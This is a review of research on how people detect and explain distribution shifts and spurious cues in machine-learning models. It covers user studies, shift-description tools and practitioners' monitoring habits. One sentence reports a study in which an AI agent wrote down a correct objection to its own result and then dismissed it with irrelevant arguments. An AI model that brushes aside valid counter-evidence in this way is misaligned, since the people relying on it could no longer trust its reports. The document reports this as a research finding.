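*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies whether people notice that a model relies on an irrelevant cue without being told to look for one. In their example, an engineer receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

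Researchers trained models on images in which one class always carried an artificial cue: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. They warned one of two groups about possible irrelevant cues. Some participants saw a heat map of the pixels that influenced the answer. Some saw a chart of how strongly the answer depended on certain concepts, and others saw the training images that had influenced the answer most. A control group saw only the model's answers. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median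 ratings.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept chart | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the defective model. The explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so some people may have sensed a problem. But people who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3. With a warning, only the concept chart led people to reject the defective model. That method tests only concepts chosen in advance, so somebody has to suspect the cue before it can appear on the chart.

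The heat maps also worked much worse for the blurred background than for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag, depending on the method and dataset, and from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. Maps for models that ignored the tag also highlighted it, with similarities from 0.41 to 0.81, so a viewer could easily conclude that those models relied on it.

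An engineer who gets an unexplained alarm is in the same position as the participants who had no warning. The comparison is limited because those participants rated a model and didn't have to say what had changed between two datasets. Researchers also disagree somewhat about the explanation methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some may reveal unknown cues, but its score rates the methods themselves, not how well people use them.

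### The pull of the first explanation

Once people have an explanation, they tend to find support for it. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of self-diagnosis with AI, cites a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson that describes three forms of this *confirmation bias*: people search for evidence selectively, interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of their belief and remember selectively, usually without meaning to. An engineer who suspects that snow caused a shift may look for white patches, count a pale concrete road as snow and forget the photographs that had no snow.

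Balayn and colleagues gave 18 machine learning practitioners a set of tools for finding faults in an image classifier. Two thirds succeeded, but some named the wrong fault, which the researchers attribute to confirmation bias.

*HIVE* (2021) uses the same term for a different result. Its participants saw a model's guess of a bird's species, with a heat map as the explanation, and judged whether the guess was right. They accepted 72.4% of the correct guesses and 67.2% of the wrong ones. However, the researchers had removed the species names so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge, which left them with little earlier belief to confirm. The result may just show that people readily accept an answer that comes with an explanation.

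*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 online participants learned to predict a classifier's answers, in one case for a model trained on a biased set of husky and wolf photographs. Uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the answers than having no explanations. Irrelevant images on a monitoring page might mislead an engineer in the same way, but the experiments didn't test that.

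Experience may not keep people from settling on wrong explanations. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore Titanic passenger data with SHAP, a tool that shows how much each feature contributed to a model's prediction. The experts formed hypotheses early, and many stopped consulting the charts once they felt they understood enough. The novices returned to the charts more often, but they also made up stories to explain them. One suggested that passengers with expensive tickets survived more often because they probably had more lifeboats, which the charts couldn't show.

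The novices answered 80.9% of the questions about the data and model correctly, and the experts 74.2%. With so few people and such varied scores, that difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups were about equally confident, at roughly 6 out of 7.

People may also think of the right alternative and still reject it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote down the correct objection to its own result and then dismissed it with irrelevant arguments. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should retrieve counter-evidence, whereas most retrieve examples similar to those that support the user's hypothesis. For the snow hypothesis, counter-evidence would include snowy photographs from the source data and flagged photographs without snow.

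### How to check an explanation

The engineer can test the snow hypothesis by counting snowy photographs in fresh random samples:

1. **State the hypothesis as a rule.** "Snow covers part of the road or the roadside" is clear enough for someone else to apply. Johnson and colleagues wrote similar rules. For "people feeding a giraffe", a photograph had to include a person, with food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth.
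2. **Draw new photographs.** The engineer takes 200 at random from the source data and 200 from the target data, ignoring the ranking. The flagged photographs suggested the hypothesis, so they can't also confirm it.
3. **Count blind.** The engineer mixes the 400 photographs and hides dates, file names and anything else that reveals where they came from. A colleague then applies the rule to each one.
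4. **Compare the shares.** Only after the count does the engineer sort the results by dataset.

Suppose the colleague finds snow in 12 of the 200 source photographs (6%) and 46 of the 200 target photographs (23%). If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the size of each sample, the difference with its 95% margin of error is

p₂ − p₁ ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = 0.17 ± 0.067

Snow has become more common by 17 percentage points, give or take 6.7. With only 20 photographs from each dataset and the same shares of snowy ones, the margin would be 21 points, and the engineer couldn't rule out that nothing had changed.

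An engineer who tests several explanations needs a wider margin, because each test is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. For five explanations, a simple correction replaces 1.96 with 2.58, which widens the margin to 8.8 points, and the rise in snow is still clear. Explanations that the engineer dropped after looking at the data also count as tests. Zgraggen and colleagues found that correcting for all of a user's comparisons, including those that led to no insight, works about as well as validating on separate data.

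The same photographs can help to separate snow from dusk. Suppose the colleague also records the light:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, dusk | 3 | 30 |
| Snow, daylight | 9 | 16 |
| No snow, dusk | 37 | 31 |
| No snow, daylight | 151 | 123 |

"Earlier sunsets" is a poor explanation of the shift, even though dusk has risen from 20% to 30.5% of all photographs, a rise that is also larger than its margin of error. The extra dusk photographs are all snowy. Among photographs without snow, the share taken at dusk is 20% in both datasets, and shorter days should have raised it there as well.

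### Rerunning the detector

The count shows that snow has become more common, but other things may have changed too. To find out, the engineer removes the snowy photographs from both datasets and runs the detector again. If it still detects a shift, snow doesn't fully explain the change.

With 1,000 photographs in each dataset, this removes about 60 from the source and 230 from the target. The domain classifier's test assumes equal numbers, so the engineer keeps 770 of each. Someone has to check all 2,000 photographs for snow, which takes about 100 minutes at three seconds each. Software could do it faster but might miss less typical snowy scenes, much as CLIP favoured clear views of broccoli.

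If the alarm stops, it may just be because smaller datasets make a shift harder to detect. The engineer can check this by drawing 770 photographs at random from each full dataset and running the detector on those. If it usually raises an alarm on the random selections but not on the snow-free ones, the snowy photographs account for most of the shift it detected.

The engineer can balance the snow instead of removing it, by keeping all 60 snowy source photographs but only 49 of the 230 snowy target photographs, so that snow makes up 6% of each dataset. Any changes within the snowy photographs stay in the data, but the detector may miss them. In the table, the share of snowy photographs taken at dusk rises from 25% to 65%, but this is a change of only about two percentage points across the full balanced datasets. Comparing the snowy source photographs directly with the snowy target photographs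 would be better.

Some software now includes parts of this procedure. *VISLIX* (2025) lets users describe a suspected group of errors in words and then calculates how the model performs on it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) instructs an AI agent to keep experimenting until it has proved or disproved all its hypotheses.

### What the check cannot show

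The detector may have responded to something other than snow, even if removing the snowy photographs stops the alarm. If most of those photographs come from new cars with a different camera, removing them also removes most of the new camera's photographs, so the alarm might stop even if the detector had responded only to the camera. The engineer would need snowy photographs from the old camera and snow-free ones from the new camera to tell whether the detector responded to the snow or the camera. Counting doesn't help with properties that people can't see, such as fine texture.

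The check also doesn't show whether the shift is harmful. To find out whether the model misses more stop signs in snow, the engineer needs correct labels for some of the new photographs.

Above all, the check can't identify the event that caused the shift. Winter may have come early, the company may have sent more cars to the mountains, or someone may have changed the upload settings so that cars send a photograph whenever their wheels slip. Any of these could produce 12 snowy photographs in one sample and 46 in the other. To choose between them, the engineer needs weather records, route logs and the history of software changes. Comparing photographs from routes that the cars drove in both periods would help a little. If the share of snowy photographs rose as much on those routes as it did overall, sending more cars to the mountains can't be the main cause, but the weather or the upload settings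 still could be.

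## Tools that help people describe a shift

The engineer who suspected snow could test that idea by counting photographs, but had to think of snow first. Several tools are designed to help people find a candidate explanation. They supplement the list of flagged examples with information such as a similar example from the source data, a numerical summary of the change or a description in words. Song and colleagues measured this kind of help in DeepLens, where groups and keywords nearly tripled the number of new kinds of text that people found. Most of the tools below have been evaluated only through worked examples and scores for the software, so much less is known about how they affect people's answers.

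### Matched pairs

Any two chest X-rays differ in ways that have nothing to do with a shift, such as the patient's build. An engineer who sees each new X-ray beside a similar old one can ignore many of those differences. Hulkund, Fusi and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Distribution Shift Detection using Optimal Transport*, choose the pairs with *optimal transport*, a method that finds the cheapest way to turn one dataset into another:

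1. Compute the distance d(xᵢ, zⱼ) between every source image xᵢ and every target image zⱼ.
2. Give the images in each dataset equal weight, and find the matching πᵢⱼ that moves all the source weight onto the target images at the lowest total cost, Σ πᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, zⱼ).
3. Keep the pairs with a large πᵢⱼ and rank them by πᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, zⱼ). The pairs at the top show the largest change.

Unlike a nearest-neighbour search, optimal transport has to match every source image, including the children's X-rays. Because the target data contain only adults, some pairs would show a child next to an adult, probably near the top of the ranking. These pairs would help people identify the closure of the children's ward, which nearest neighbours don't reveal.

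In one demonstration, Hulkund and colleagues added noise only to the 1s in MNIST. Most digits matched digits of the same kind, but the noisy 1s matched clean 8s. In a second demonstration, the target data contained bicycles photographed at night, while all the other photographs were taken by day. The night-time bicycles matched daytime motorcycles, possibly because both look dark.

The matches point to the affected class, but they can also mislead. When a daytime motorcycle appears beside a night-time bicycle, the viewer sees a different vehicle and different lighting, but only the lighting difference is part of the shift.

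Changes in class proportions cause a similar problem. Suppose pneumonia rises from 100 in 1,000 X-rays to 200 in 1,000. At least 100 of the new pneumonia images then have to be paired with old X-rays without pneumonia. The engineer would see clear lungs beside hazy ones and might conclude that the scanner now produces haze.

Hulkund and colleagues' method also uses the class labels of both datasets, which the hospital wouldn't yet have for its new X-rays. Ordinary optimal transport works without labels. The paper's results are illustrations and don't show whether the pairs give people more insight.

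### Simplified maps

With matched pairs, the engineer still has to work out what the pairs have in common. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, instead summarise the change as a map T, a rule that turns the source data into something close to the target data. The simplest map adds the difference between the two averages to every input:

T(x) = x + (μ_target − μ_source)

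For patient records, this might mean "add four years to every patient's age". Many other maps can fit the same data. If both datasets form round, bell-shaped clouds, you can rotate the source cloud by any angle before moving it, and it will still land on the target. Kulinski and Inouye prefer maps that move the data as little as possible, so they minimise

average of c(x, T(x)) + λ · φ(T(source), target)

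Here c is the squared distance an input moves, φ measures how much the moved data still differ from the target, and λ sets the balance between the two. The map must also be one that a person can understand.

A *k-sparse map* changes only k features. If A is the set of the k features whose averages differ most, then for each feature j

T(x)ⱼ = xⱼ + (μⱼ,target − μⱼ,source) if j is in A, and T(x)ⱼ = xⱼ otherwise.

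A *k-cluster map* divides the data into k groups and moves each group by its own amount:

T(x) = x + (μ_g,target − μ_g,source), where g is the group that x belongs to.

The software forms the groups by pairing source and target inputs using optimal transport and then clustering the pairs, so each source group has a counterpart in the target data.

A larger k usually gives a closer fit but a longer explanation. To help users choose, Kulinski and Inouye define

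PercentExplained = 1 − W²(T(source), target) / W²(source, target)

where W² is the lowest total cost of moving one dataset onto the other, with cost measured as squared distance. Suppose the new X-rays are 3 units darker and have 4 units less contrast, and nothing else has changed. W² is then 3² + 4² = 25. A map that changes only the contrast leaves 9, so it explains 64% of the shift.

The choice of A can leave out a feature that has changed if its average has not. For example, if the hospital loses its youngest and oldest patients, the average age may stay the same, and a k-sparse map will probably omit age even though the mix of ages has changed substantially.

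### What the maps found

Kulinski and Inouye tried the k-cluster map on US census records from 1994, with men as the source and women as the target. The difference in averages showed that the share of people earning more than $50,000 was 20 percentage points lower among women than among men. With four clusters, the largest income gap appeared among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the share of high earners fell from nearly 100% for men to 38% for women.

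The software used income, along with age and education, to form the clusters, so it could put high-earning men into a cluster of their own. The figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly all middle-aged men with a degree earned more than $50,000.

The k-sparse map did less well on text. The researchers compared non-toxic with toxic online comments about women, treating each of about 30,000 words as a feature. The ten words whose averages changed most included "stupid", "white" and "church", but together they explained only 0.3% of the shift. A more flexible version, which changes each comment by a different amount, explained 10.5% with ten words. The two lists shared only "white" and "like", so an engineer's explanation could depend heavily on which version they used.

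For images, a rule such as "make pixel 4,017 brighter" doesn't help people understand a shift. Kulinski and Inouye therefore trained a network to translate pictures of stained tissue between five hospitals. Each row of pictures shows the same piece of tissue as each hospital might have stained it, so the viewer can compare the hospitals' styles. The researchers concluded from these rows that every hospital had a characteristic level of staining. They had seen only weak signs of this in unpaired samples, and a heat map for a domain classifier hadn't helped.

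But translation networks tend to change style and preserve content. On faces, the network could turn blond hair brown but couldn't make people with a fringe bald. If a hospital had both a new stain and a new disease, the translated images might show only the stain.

Kulinski and Inouye said that evaluation with people was out of scope, so they gave examples of these maps but didn't measure whether users draw correct conclusions from them. PercentExplained measures how well a map fits the data, but users can still misunderstand a map that fits perfectly.

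### Maps that change the wrong thing

A map can fit the data as a whole and still propose odd changes for some groups. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (Stein, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which people with low incomes are mapped to people with high incomes. The k-cluster map explained 87% of the shift overall but only 73.6% within the female group, and it changed the recorded sex of 24.5% of the people. A policymaker looking for ways to raise people's incomes could do little with those changes of sex.

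Their repair divides the data into groups g, such as men and women, and looks for the map with the best result in its worst group:

maximise over T: the smallest PercentExplained of any group g

In the example, this raised the figure for women to 81.8% and lowered the overall figure only slightly, to 86.6%. The table shows results on four larger tests, before and after the repair. A change is feasible if it doesn't alter anything the researchers declared fixed, such as a person's sex.

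| Data | Explained overall | Explained in the worst group | Inputs with a feasible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 24.9% → 24.3% | 6.1% → 21.9% | 84.7% → 100% |
| Breast cancer measurements | 85.4% → 84.5% | 53.3% → 73.2% | 58.5% → 58.5% |
| Online comments | 12.7% → 6.2% | 3.9% → 6.2% | 57.5% → 61.8% |
| Photographs of mammals | 4.5% → 12.3% | −16.6% → −4.7% | 21.0% → 48.6% |

A negative value means that the map moved a group further from its target. On the photographs, the original map turned antelopes into porcupines by deleting "horns" from their captions and adding "spiky". The repaired map turned them into horses, which, like antelopes, have hooves.

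The repair works less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. Stein and colleagues write that it reduces the overall fit only slightly, but the fit fell by half on the online comments. They also write that it always makes explanations more feasible, but feasibility didn't change on the breast cancer data. They wanted explanations to stay stable when someone slightly alters the source data, but worst-case stability fell a little on two of the four datasets.

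Some of the odd maps can also be useful. If the share of women in the data rises, a map that changes some men into women describes the shift correctly, as long as the reader understands that the mix of people has changed, not the individuals. The repair, which compares men only with men and women only with women, can't show a change in their proportions. It is therefore more useful to a policymaker looking for something to act on than to an engineer trying to find out what changed. Stein and colleagues evaluated it with numerical scores and examples, which don't show which kind of map people understand better.

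### Concepts and prototypes

A concept-based explanation starts from a list of concepts, such as "pacemaker", "haze" and "marker in the corner". Software scores every source and target image for each concept and reports the concepts whose average score has changed most. The engineer gets an answer in familiar terms if the software recognises the concepts reliably. But the list has the same limitation as the concept chart that Adebayo and colleagues tested on people. Their test didn't ask anyone to name a shift.

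A prototype-based explanation divides the images into groups and shows one typical image from each, along with the group's share of the source and target data. After the children's ward closed, the engineer might see a child's X-ray labelled "10% before, 0% now". This makes changes in proportion easy to see, which a list of flagged images doesn't. But the engineer still has to infer from one typical image what the group has in common, and a slight darkening of every image might leave all the shares unchanged.

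Sharifi Noorian and colleagues came closest to testing prototypes on people. They experimented with representative images and found no significant benefit.

### Descriptions in words

Tools that use language models can suggest properties that nobody has listed. The model proposes many possible differences, often from a small sample, and the tool then checks each one on all the data and ranks the results. The engineer receives a short list of differences, such as "snow on the road" or "parked lorries".

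*GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) is an early tool for describing shifts between image datasets. It collects phrases from a dataset's labels and from GPT-2, an early language model, and turns each into a pair of opposite descriptions, such as "a photo of a cat with grass" and "a photo of a cat without grass". CLIP then measures how strongly each image aligns with the difference between the two descriptions. If these scores differ between the datasets, the phrase is a candidate explanation, and the tool ranks the candidates by p-value.

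Zhu and colleagues tested the ranking on 100 pairs of image sets that showed the same kind of object in different surroundings. With an average of 66 candidates taken from the labels, the top five included a correct candidate 63% of the time. The figure was 71% on a second test about objects' attributes, which had an average of 14 candidates.

The second result is weaker than it looks because the researchers accepted the label of either set as correct, so about two of the 14 candidates would count. Five random picks would include at least one of them about 60% of the time. In the first test, random picks would succeed only about 15% of the time, so the ranking clearly helped there.

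Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, did something similar for text and called the task D5. Their tool also takes a goal, such as "compare the side effects of two drugs". A language model reads a few random texts from each collection, together with the goal, and proposes hypotheses until there are 60. Another model then estimates the validity of each hypothesis h:

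V(h) = share of texts in collection A for which h is true − share in collection B

This is the same difference in shares that the engineer calculated for snow.

To measure accuracy, Zhong and colleagues generated 300 pairs of text collections that differed in two ways. For example, one collection might be in English and mostly about sport, and the other in French and mostly about art. If the goal concerned the topic, the answer "is in English" counted as wrong. The best version of their system, with GPT-4 as the proposer, named the right difference 27% of the time. Accuracy fell to 15% without the goal, and to 5% when the researchers also removed the checking step. A monitoring team often has no goal to supply, because it doesn't yet know what kind of change to look for.

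The researchers also ran the tool on 675 real comparisons, which produced 3,296 descriptions. They picked out 21 promising ones and paid crowd workers to judge whether each description was true of individual texts. The workers' judgements supported 13 of them, including one that reviews of a budget airline mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of its parent company. The tool estimated that difference at 38 percentage points, but it was 16 based on the workers' judgements. The tool's estimate was also higher for the other four descriptions that the paper discusses in detail.

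The crowd workers checked descriptions they were given, so Zhong and colleagues didn't measure how well people find a difference with the tool's help. They also warn against inferring a cause from the result. For example, women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's did, but that might be because women mention people of all kinds more often.

### VisDiff and the people who did its task

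Most of these evaluations don't show how well people would do without the tool. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a figure for this, collected mainly to check the test data.

The VisDiff tool draws 20 images at random from each set and captions them. GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes ten differences. The tool does this three times, and CLIP then scores every proposed difference on all the images. The score is an AUROC that measures how well the difference separates the two sets.

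The researchers tested it on 187 pairs of image sets with a known difference. The differences ranged from obvious ones, such as dogs versus cats in a park, to subtle ones, such as people doing yoga versus people meditating in the mountains, or men wearing Rolex versus Omega watches.

Annotators looked at both sets in each pair and wrote down up to five differences, though they usually gave one or two. They then saw the reference answer and judged it. Averaged over three annotations for each pair:

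- 96% accepted the reference answer as a correct difference
- 93% considered it the best description of the difference
- 76% said that it matched a difference they had written themselves

The annotators recognised a correct answer more often than they came up with it. In about a fifth of cases, they accepted a difference that they hadn't named. An engineer who reads a list of suggestions may benefit in the same way. But nearly all the answers the annotators judged were correct, so the study doesn't show how often they would have accepted a plausible wrong one.

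VisDiff's top answer was correct about 75% of the time across all 187 pairs, and one of its top five was correct about 90% of the time. These figures are only roughly comparable with the human results, because GPT-4 graded the tool's answers and gave half credit for partial matches, while the annotators judged whether their own answers matched.

That last point probably makes the 76% too high, since people may be generous when they mark their own work. The test was also much easier than identifying a shift from a monitoring page. In most pairs, the researchers had collected the sets so that every image in the first showed the difference and none in the second did. By contrast, when tuberculosis patients make up 10% of the new X-rays, the other 90% show nothing unusual. Each pair was meant to contain a single difference, and the annotators knew there was one to find. Few of the differences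 were in image quality, size or position, although such differences are common in practice and can be hard to see.

The annotators were at a disadvantage in some ways. Most people lack the knowledge to tell a glass of Merlot from a glass of Cabernet Sauvignon, and an engineer usually knows the source data better than an annotator who is new to it. Web searches also return some wrong images, so an annotator could have reported a real difference that wasn't the reference answer. Even so, a monitoring team would probably name the change less than 76% of the time when only some of the images show it.

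VisDiff's captions sometimes leave out the detail that matters. For example, VisDiff missed the difference between cupcakes topped with buttercream and cupcakes topped with fondant. Its CLIP-based ranking can also score an overly narrow description too highly, such as "seagulls in flight" for a set of many kinds of bird.

A rare change may never be ranked, because the tool samples only 60 target images. If 1% of the target images show the change, there is a 55% chance that none of the sampled images will.

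A description can also go beyond what the images show. VisDiff's top description of ImageNetV2, a later dataset made to imitate ImageNet, was "photos taken from Instagram". Dunlap and colleagues took this as a sign that the photos were more recent, and the upload dates confirmed it. But according to the metadata, the photos came from Flickr. The description could get the source wrong because CLIP had only measured how well the photos matched the phrase.

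### Results from 2026

The models behind these scores are now several generations old. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, repeated the approach with newer models whose weights are public. A street scene contains many objects, so they cut out each car, pedestrian or sign with some of its surroundings and compared sets of these cut-outs. Their proposer takes the images as input, without captions.

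The table sets VisDiff's scores from 2023 beside theirs from 2026. The tests differ, so the scores don't measure progress.

| Year | Test pairs | Right description ranked first | Right description in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Web images, easy differences | 88% | 99% |
| 2023 | Web images, medium differences | 75% | 86% |
| 2023 | Web images, hard differences | 61% | 80% |
| 2026 | Web images of traffic | 73% | 88% |
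| 2026 | Driving data, sorted by CLIP | 64% | 80% |
| 2026 | Driving data, sorted by human labels | 56% | 78% |

Images from real vehicles were harder than web images, partly because many of the cut-outs were small, blurred or dark. Some of the labelled differences are also hard for people to see, such as the difference between a parked car and a stopped car with the driver inside. Stronger models than these existed in 2026, so the scores may understate what such a tool could achieve.

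Truetsch and colleagues then added unrelated images to both sets. Accuracy held up until about half the images were unrelated and then dropped quickly. None of their methods worked reliably when the difference was very rare, and real differences can be extremely rare. For example, in one of the driving datasets they used, only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances.

They also ran a version of the no-shift trial that the studies of people lacked. They mixed the two sets and split them again at random, so that no real difference remained. A model that proposed and ranked differences in a single step still gave the original difference in 35% of cases. It had apparently picked up two kinds of image in the mixture and assigned one kind to each set. Checking every proposal against all the images largely prevents this mistake, because after the random split each kind is about as common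 in one set as in the other.

In a final example, the researchers compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston without knowing the right answer. Five of the top eight descriptions concerned construction work, and another was "people wearing t-shirts". The researchers found support for all eight in the dataset's labels and outside sources such as temperature records.

Some of the eight descriptions had an AUROC of only about 0.54, so a random pedestrian from Singapore fitted the description better than one from Boston about 54% of the time. An engineer with twenty pictures from each city could easily miss differences that small. Truetsch and colleagues didn't test whether engineers would miss them, or whether engineers who read the descriptions would understand the shift correctly.

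## Human inspection in the monitoring of deployed models

A team running a deployed model has to decide what caused an alarm and whether to act on it. Besides example inputs, the team usually has other sources of information, such as logs, customer records and colleagues who know the business. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues asked practitioners which of these they use.

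### What teams do after an alarm

The researchers held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Seventeen were data scientists, 15 were machine learning engineers, three ran the underlying computer platforms and two had business roles. In sessions of about an hour, each group mapped its system on a poster, then described how real incidents were discovered and how they traced them.

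In six of the seven sessions, teams tracked summary statistics of the model's predictions, such as the share of positive answers. In five, they tracked statistics of the inputs, such as the share of missing values. The paper lists 18 kinds of information that teams record, and none is a selection of example inputs. The industries involved may partly explain this, since a bank's customer records are harder to understand at a glance than photographs. The study therefore provides more evidence about how teams investigate an alarm than about how well they interpret flagged images.

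Data engineers check the tables, machine learning engineers watch the predictions, and business analysts watch the decisions that follow from them. In five sessions, teams also relied on the informal judgement of colleagues, whom one practitioner called "our monitoring tool."

Participants in five sessions could detect shifts easily but struggled to tell a technical fault from a harmless change. Holidays, sales campaigns and supply problems constantly change business data. A failed processing job can move the same statistics by the same amount, so the size of a change doesn't show whether anyone needs to fix it. The outcomes that would show this often arrive late, and sometimes the model's actions make them impossible to observe. If a system recommends one article, nobody finds out how the reader would have responded to another. Some teams avoid this problem by not acting on the predictions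 for a small group of users, but regulation or business risk prevents others from doing so.

Knowing which groups a shift affects can help people identify its cause. One team saw its predictions shift in every customer group, with more false positives in some groups and more false negatives in others. A national holiday would probably have affected only one country, so a change in all groups suggested an internal fault. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied the data. The engineer at the hospital could check whether the X-rays have changed in every department or only in the one with the new scanner.

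Other faults took much longer to find. One team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that imports the data. Another noticed only after a few months that a filter was discarding a quarter of its data. A third team found a similar fault quickly because it had a diagram of every step in its data processing, but participants in only two of the seven sessions described such diagrams. Teams recorded changes to their software and settings, but their tools didn't automatically match those changes to alarms.

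Looking at inputs would have helped with some of these incidents. One team investigated a drop in the number of predictions and found that one of the model's inputs was arriving empty, which anyone who opened a few records could have seen. But when a faulty filter removes records it should keep, the remaining records look normal.

A wrong diagnosis can also harm a model's performance. One practitioner described a model that was retrained on data affected by a temporary event. The model adapted to the event, and its performance fell when the pattern disappeared.

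Leest and colleagues relied on participants' accounts and didn't check them against dashboards or incident records. In four of the seven sessions, participants described monitoring at an early stage, so the results may not apply to companies with better tools. But such companies may be a minority, since 77% of respondents to a survey the paper cites had either no monitoring tools or only custom-built ones.

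### False alarms

Participants in two sessions said that broad monitoring produced many false positives. One team responds only when several signals change together, such as the share of missing values in one input and the distribution of the predictions. This reduces false alarms, but the team could miss a harmful shift that affects only one signal.

False alarms can outnumber real ones. A monitor that tests for shift every day at the 5% level is expected to raise about 18 false alarms a year. If it also catches two harmful shifts in that year, only about one alarm in ten matters. An engineer who has found nothing wrong several times in a row may well look less carefully the next time. Research on visual search gives some reason to expect this, although it deals with targets in pictures, not alarms.

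### Rare changes

Suppose a change affects 2% of the new X-rays and the engineer looks at 50 of them at random. The probability that none of the 50 shows the change is

0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36

The engineer would need to look at 149 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected image. A single odd X-ray is easy to dismiss, but three or more might look like a pattern. The engineer would need to look at about 310 images to have a 95% chance of seeing that many.

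People often miss a rare target even when it is in front of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the displays did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

Experts also miss more targets in their normal work when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the workload of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in about three hours,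 with cancer in half of the cases, and missed 12%. Every reader found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in the share of cancers, and the six radiologists also knew that the second session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation probably can't explain the gap, since people should try harder when they think they are reading a real patient's scan. The radiologists also raised more false alarms in the second session (27% against 20%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant), which fits the idea that people are quicker to report something they expect to see.

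Very rare targets may be much harder still to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items.

| Study | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues: tools in photographs | 7% (in 50% of displays) | 30% (in 1% of displays) |
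| Evans and colleagues: cancers in mammograms | 12% (in 50% of cases) | 30% (in about 1% of cases) |
| Association for Psychological Science: illegal items in a game | 8% (items that appeared more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time) |

Miss rates vary a lot between groups and tasks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of displays or fewer.

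If the engineer also misses 30% of the affected X-rays, the chance of noticing at least one in a random sample of 50 falls from 64% to 51%. The chance in practice could be lower, because the people in these experiments knew what they were looking for.

These results give another reason to show people flagged examples. In the earlier tuberculosis example, flagging raised the share of affected X-rays from 10% to 53%, close to the 50% at which people missed few targets. When the share started at 1%, flagging raised it to only 9%, so the engineer would still be looking for something rare.

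### Can people learn to miss less?

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the picture they haven't looked at yet.

Planting known targets worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. They found significantly more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, some or all of which contained a T. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into scans of real bags in a similar way, mainly to train and assess staff.

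A hospital could plant a few X-rays with known changes on the monitoring page, but this would probably help only with changes the team had thought of. When Becker and colleagues used two kinds of target, how much people improved on each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If the same applies to monitoring deployed models, a few short inspections might work better than one long one.

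### Why visible shifts can be harmless

An engineer who sees a change clearly can't tell from its appearance whether it harms the model. Rabanser and colleagues split COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides, into source data with views from 0 to 175 degrees and target data with views from 180 to 355 degrees. The two sets therefore showed opposite sides of each object. Their tests detected a clear shift, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. A person comparing two opposite views of a mug would probably notice that the handle had moved, and might wrongly conclude that the model needed retraining.

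The opposite happens with *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. One way to create them is to work out whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the model's error, and then to change every pixel by a small amount in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the model's error, ∇ₓL is how much the error changes with each pixel, and ε is the size of the change to the image. If ε is small enough, the altered image looks the same as the original to a person. Rabanser and colleagues included such images in their tests, and their best detector found the shift 43% of the time with 100 target images and 83% with 1,000.

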